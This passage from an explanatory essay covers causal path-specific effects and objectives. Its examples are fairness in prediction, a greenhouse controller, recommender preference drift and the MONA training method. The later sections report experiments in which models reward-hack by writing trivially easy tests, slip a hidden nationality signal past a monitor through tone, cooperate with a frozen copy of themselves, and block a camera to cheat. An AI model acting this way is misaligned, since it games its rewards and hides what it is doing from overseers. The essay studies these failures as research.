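They tested the approach on records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. They treated race's effect on predicted reoffending through prior convictions as fair and its direct effect as unfair. In an unrestricted model, the direct effect of changing a defendant's race from white to Black was to multiply the odds of reoffending by 1.3. Limiting this factor to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8 to 66.4 percent, while leaving race out reduced it to 64.0 percent.

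Cancellation causes trouble for this approach when the data don't determine the effect along the unfair route. In that case, Nabi and Shpitser suggest limiting the combined effect along a larger group of routes, but they warn that this works only if the combined effect is at least as big as the unfair one, for example because all the routes have effects in the same direction. In the Berkeley example with the bonus, the effects along the two routes already cancel to zero, so limiting their combined effect would not reduce either one.

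Some methods deliberately make two effects cancel. Suppose gender unfairly lowers a test score $M$, which affects a hiring prediction both directly and through a second score, $L$. If a one-point rise in $M$ raises the prediction by one point through $L$, a designer can give $M$ a direct weight of −1, so that $M$ has no total effect on the prediction. Chiappa and Gillam criticize a method of this kind because it also discards everything legitimate that $M$ reveals about the applicant. They would instead correct the score. If gender lowered a woman's score from 6 to 5, the program should treat it as 6, which keeps the information about her ability.

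Ashurst and colleagues show that a route everyone considers fair can carry unfair effects after training. In their example, human reviewers give a score of 5 to degrees in both mathematics and statistics, but unfairly add 1 point for men and subtract 1 for women. Men make up 80% of the mathematicians and 20% of the statisticians. A program given only the degree therefore learns to predict the reviewers' average scores of 5.6 for mathematics and 4.4 for statistics.

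Gender lowers women's average prediction through the degree, even though the program never sees gender and using an applicant's degree seems reasonable. Women are 60 percentage points less likely than men to have a mathematics degree, so the effect is $0.6 \times 1.2 = 0.72$ points. Gender had no effect on the reviewers' scores through the degree, and the paper calls the increase a path-specific introduced effect. The overall gap between men and women shrinks from 2 points to 0.72, so comparing the total gaps would suggest that the program had only reduced the bias.

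The graphical test for this effect resembles the one for response incentives. If the chosen routes to the prediction include one that passes from the attribute through a useful observation, then in at least one model with that diagram, every optimal predictor has an introduced effect. The test does not show how often this happens. Ashurst and colleagues generated 1,000 random models whose diagrams allowed optimal predictors to widen the overall gap between groups. When predictions were scored only as right or wrong, the gap widened by more than 0.01 in only 20 percent of the models.

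In the degree example, Chiappa and Gillam's kind of correction would work. If the training data also includes gender, the program learns to predict 6 for men and 4 for women, whatever their degree. The designer can then enter "man" for every applicant at prediction time, so mathematicians and statisticians of either gender all get a 6.

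## Where the views part: a route is cut or the backup fails

Suppose pumping is free and the mains are perfectly reliable until the town disconnects them for good, dropping the reliability $r$ from 1 to 0. In cases A, B and C, groundwater is then the plants' only source of water, so the total effect of pumping rises from 0 to 1. An engineer would have liked a warning about the groundwater while the mains were still running, but only some of the definitions give one.

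| Measured while the mains are perfect | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect of pumping | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intention to bring up groundwater | absent | absent | absent |
| Instrumental control incentive, all optimal policies | absent | absent | absent |
| Instrumental control incentive, some optimal policy | present | absent | absent |
| Effect along $D \to X \to U$ alone, from pumping | 1 | 1 | 0 |
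| Effect of groundwater with the mains forced off | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the last row flags the groundwater in all three cases, because it describes the greenhouse after the disconnection. Since $X = D$, the effect of groundwater with the mains forced off is the new total effect of pumping. The engineer must therefore decide in advance which failure worries her. The path-specific effect comes closest, but in case C it holds the mains on, so it doesn't show how much the plants would need the well without them.

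Policies that tie at $r = 1$ can also perform differently once the mains are gone. A controller that pumps with probability $p$ gets 1 while the mains are perfect, so always pumping and never pumping are both optimal. Once the mains are gone, it gets only $p$ on average. If nobody updates its model, a controller that always pumps keeps the plants alive, but one that never pumps lets them die.

The instrumental control incentive gives a better warning when the mains deteriorate slowly. At a pumping cost of 0.05 and $r = 0.99$, the controller leaves the pump off and has no intention to bring up groundwater. The incentive is still present in all three cases, because free groundwater would add 0.01. If $r$ then falls to 0.9, the controller starts to pump every day. The incentive on a means the agent never uses, which seemed odd earlier, is the warning the engineer needed here. It is missing only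 when the mains are perfect.

### Scoring an agent as if a variable had been left alone

A designer can also cut a route on purpose by changing the agent's objective and leaving the world as it is. Farquhar and colleagues proposed path-specific objectives in 2022 to do this. Their proposal is meant to protect what they call delicate state, a part of the environment that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are an example. It may be wrong to rank beliefs at all, so we can't simply reward a program for giving its users the right ones. A market price can also be delicate, because the law may forbid anyone to move it deliberately.

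Their solution is to score each decision as if the delicate variable had taken the value it would have had under a default action. If the groundwater $X$ is delicate and the default is $d^*$, the score for decision $d$ is

$$S(d) = \mathbb{E}[U_{d,\,X_{d^*}}],$$

which is the nested counterfactual again, now as a training target. Up to a constant, it equals the path-specific effect of $d$ along every route that avoids the groundwater. No route from the decision to the score passes through $X$, so the controller has no instrumental control incentive on it.

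Suppose the engineer wants to protect the well this way. In case A with perfect mains, the score is

$$S(d) = \max(d^*,\ 1 - d).$$

If the default is pumping, the imagined groundwater always waters the plants. Both commands score 1, so the controller is indifferent and may keep pumping every day. If the default is not pumping, there is no imagined groundwater. Pumping then shuts the mains and scores 0, while leaving the pump off scores 1, so the controller strictly prefers the mains.

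| Perfect backup, free pumping | True utility: pump / don't | Score, default "pump": pump / don't | Score, default "don't pump": pump / don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| A, additive | 1 / 1 | 1 / 2 | 0 / 1 |
| B | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| C | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| D | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 |

In the additive variant, the controller prefers the mains by one point under either default, although its true utility gave it no preference. The new objective leaves out the groundwater that pumping adds but still includes the mains water that pumping removes. Cutting one of two routes whose effects cancel can therefore create a preference that the full objective lacked.

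This suits the engineer if she only wants to protect the well. But if the town is short of mains water, she has turned a controller that was indifferent to which supply it used into one that will use only the scarce one.

In case B the controller reaches the plants only through the groundwater, so cutting that route leaves it with no influence on its score and no reason to prefer one action over another. But this depends on where the engineer makes the cut. Farquhar and colleagues remove the arrows that lead into the delicate variable. If the engineer removed only the arrow from the groundwater to the plants and let the sensor read the real pipe, the scores for case B would be the same as for case A. With "don't pump" as the default, the controller would score higher with the pipe empty, because that opens the mains. It would again have an incentive to control the groundwater, this time to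 keep it low.

Case D shows that the absence of an incentive may change little. With "don't pump" as the default, the controller still gives the command every day to get the tank water, which also draws groundwater. With "pump" as the default, the score is calculated as if the plants received groundwater, whatever happens. If there is any penalty for giving the command, the controller stops giving it, and the plants get no water while the score stays at 1.

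The same thing can happen when a backup fails. In case A with the mains disconnected, both commands score 1 under the default "pump" and 0 under the default "don't pump", because the objective rules out using the well as a means. The controller therefore has no reason to pump under either default, although pumping is now the only way to save the plants.

### Choosing the default

The greenhouse has only two possible default actions, yet whether the controller has a preference depends on which one is chosen. For agents that act over many steps, Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to estimate what the delicate variable would have done. The designer can simulate a default policy that she trusts, which they consider the most principled. If she can't simulate the whole system, she can write a rule for how the variable tends to change by itself. Or she can freeze the variable at its present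 value, which works if it would have changed little. In all three, the estimate must not depend on anything the agent's action affects, because that would bring back the incentive.

In an example of the frozen version, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and gets 10. The path-specific agent evaluates the short path as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path.

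If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent does take the short path, because the frozen value is now "in the river". To test this, the experimenters made the agent act at random one time in ten, so that it sometimes barged by accident and then took the short path. Its average reward rose to 1.43, but that reward left out a penalty of 11 for each barge. With the penalty included, it averaged 0.9, compared with 1 for a path-specific agent that made no random moves and −1 for the ordinary agent.

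### Drifting tastes and the stability assumption

Farquhar and colleagues also tried path-specific objectives in a recommender system simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020. The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step the system is given a sample of users, picks an article for each and gets a reward of 1 for every click. Users who click become more loyal, so they appear more often. Users also become more interested in whatever they are shown.

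The system is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks. Every 10 steps, copies of the best-performing networks replace the worst. This selection causes the problem because it favors networks whose users have become more predictable. The experimenters treated preferences as delicate but allowed the system to influence loyalty, reasoning that a service may earn loyalty by being good. They therefore computed the selection score as if preferences had followed a default course. They tried all three kinds of default, with random recommendations as the trusted policy, and ran the simulation for 2,000 steps with 100 random seeds.

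All three versions reduced the drift in preferences, and the one based on a default policy did slightly better than the others. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15 percent longer. Krueger and colleagues' remedy was instead to move the networks between groups of users at every step. This slowed learning and so reduced drift at first, but it eventually made the networks more accurate, and preferences then drifted more.

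The drift continued under every method. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because people in this environment come to like what they see. An accurate system shows them the same topics more often, so their tastes drift faster even if the system has no incentive to change them.

This is why Farquhar and colleagues add a third condition, stability: influence that isn't aimed at the delicate variable must be unlikely to harm it. They compare this to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure in the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions. But the content that best suits a user's present views might also radicalize the user, and then an agent would radicalize people despite having no incentive to. Proving that a system is stable is much harder than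 proving that it is unstable, which takes only one bad outcome from ordinary behavior.

The recommender experiment shows only that removing the incentive removed the part of the drift that selection had added, in a simulation where the experimenters could read every user's preferences directly. A real platform would have to infer those preferences from clicks.

### When two variables carry the same information

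A further problem arises if the agent has to learn its model from data. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) gives the example of a mobile game that chooses each new player's opponent and is designed to get players to buy expensive items. If a strong opponent wins with a flashy weapon, the player overrates the weapon and buys it. To remove the incentive to inflate the player's ratings this way, the designers score each choice of opponent by what the player would have bought if those ratings had not changed.

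This works if the choice is between a plain longsword and a flashy sword that is no better. The player learns the same lesson about swordplay from either opponent. If the ratings stay at their original values, the game's prediction in both cases is that the player will buy the cheaper sword, so showing the flashy one has no benefit for the game.

Now replace the flashy sword with a flashy mace. Watching a mace in use also teaches the player how to handle one, so skill and ratings change together. Suppose the longsword costs 5 and the mace 20. The game's records fit two different models of what players pay:

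| Player's skill and ratings | Seen in the records? | Prediction if ratings decide | Prediction if skill decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword skill, original ratings | yes | 5 | 5 |
| Mace skill, inflated rating of the mace | yes | 20 | 20 |
| Mace skill, original ratings | no | 5 | 20 |

The objective depends on the case in the last row, which never occurs. If the game has learned that skill decides, the counterfactual score for showing the mace is still 20, and the game keeps choosing opponents with maces as if it were trying to inflate the ratings. Even if it has learned that ratings decide, the two opponents tie at 5, so it could still choose the mace.

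More data may not help much. A few players might learn to use the mace without overrating it, but they could be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks. The game would then base its approach to every player on this artist.

The greenhouse has the same gap. In case A, the records cover only days with either groundwater or mains water, but not both, and the plants do well on all of them. With "don't pump" as the default, the score for pumping depends on what happens with neither supply. A model that takes the maximum of the two supplies predicts dry plants, but a model in which the plants always thrive fits the records equally well and leaves the controller indifferent. The engineer could find out which model is right by jamming the pump for a day. The game's designers could try something similar, such as telling some players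 that the mace is no better than the sword, but they would have to change the ratings without changing the skill.

In a reply on the same page, Everitt said he and his coauthors agreed that a variable without a control incentive isn't safe from the agent's influence, especially if it is statistically related to utility. They had added "instrumental" to the concept's name partly to separate an agent's subgoals from its side effects. Armstrong answered that the problem was worse than side effects, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable specifically.

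Both views seem right, but about different things. If skill decides what players buy in the game's model, then the ratings aren't a means to anything in that model, and the definition correctly implies no incentive on them. The incentive is on skill, which the designers didn't think to protect. The mistake is in the learned model, and applying the definition can't reveal it because the definition takes the model as given.

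The researcher Koen Holtman, in comments on the post, was more optimistic about what the construction achieves. In his example, a program suggests five links in a row, and a user who doesn't click leaves. The user follows a link about cats half the time. The first link about pandas gets a click only 40 percent of the time, but anyone who clicks it is won over and will follow every later panda link. Five panda links therefore earn $5 \times 0.4 = 2$ clicks on average, and five cat links earn

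$$0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.03125 \approx 0.97.$$

A program that maximizes clicks shows pandas. If we score it as if opinions never changed, each panda link keeps its 40 percent chance, the five together score only about 0.66, and the program shows cats. Scoring it this way makes the program do less to change opinions.

Holtman also pointed out the method's limits. If every available post changes people's minds, the program will change minds however we score it. He prefers to say that such methods suppress an incentive, because others may remain. In the game, the designers could hold both skill and the ratings at their original values, then do the same for any other variable that affects purchases. Each step would leave the game less able to increase sales, and Holtman notes that choosing opponents at random would achieve the same result more simply.

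### Training with some routes removed

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 define objectives of this kind. In medicine, *Semi- and non-parametric approaches to individualized treatment regimes* (2026) includes a rule that picks the best treatment for each patient while holding one intermediate variable at its value under a reference treatment. Its example, from earlier work by Nabi and colleagues, is HIV therapy. The rule maximizes the patient's count of CD4 immune cells as if the patient took their pills as regularly as they would under the reference drug.

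Suppose a new drug would add 50 cells if patients took it as regularly as the old one, but its side effects make them skip doses, which lowers their count by 50. The two routes cancel, so the total effect is zero, yet the rule ranks the new drug strictly higher. This is good advice for a clinic that can help patients keep to the schedule, but it doesn't benefit patients elsewhere.

*Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) applies the idea to advertisements, some of which get clicks by confusing people. It looks for the advertisement with the best direct effect, which excludes any gain from confusion or accidental clicks. The paper acknowledges that no real intervention can generally reproduce this effect, and treats it as a measure of which advertisement is preferable.

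In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained language models with a related method. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that lead to high rewards later on. This can teach it reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) scores each action by its immediate reward and an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be, not by what actually happens later. The paper proves that the agent then has no instrumental control incentive on later states and rewards, but still has one on the overseer's approval.

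In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, which the experimenters scored on those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. Training with MONA produced a lower measured reward but better code.

In another experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The experimenters set up the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, but the ordinarily trained model learned to hint at it through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more favorably for a Welsh applicant than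 for an English one. When the experimenters switched nationalities in the applications, the ordinarily trained model's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA model's didn't change.

A second route can also restore the incentive that cutting the first one removed. In a variation on the loan experiment, the overseer let a frozen copy of the model finish the task and based its approval on the score of the result. The agent no longer had an incentive to cooperate with its own later decisions, but it could cooperate with the frozen copy, and it soon learned to pass on nationality through tone again. The approval signal had become a backup for the route that MONA was supposed to cut. Designers therefore need to check both that they have removed the later rewards and that the approval signal doesn't itself depend on outcomes.

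Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested what happens when another program learns to supply approval that doesn't depend on outcomes. The test used a small grid game from the original paper, in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and score twice. In the published results, an ordinarily trained agent cheated in 91.5 percent of runs. A MONA agent with perfect approval never cheated and did the task properly 99.9 percent of the time. Heath's best agent with learned approval never cheated either, but it did the task properly only 11.9 percent of the time.

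This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly with a single random seed. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) go further and remove every route by which the consequences of a system's answers could affect its training. Their proposed system estimates how likely statements are to be true, given a fixed set of data. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

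One of these assumptions, which resembles stability, is that the harm requires many coordinated errors, so a predictor with no reason to cause it would be very unlikely to do so by chance. The theorem doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes or from people who misuse accurate predictions. The paper also gives requirements but no algorithm for the system's first stage, which has to separate facts about the world from things people have merely claimed.
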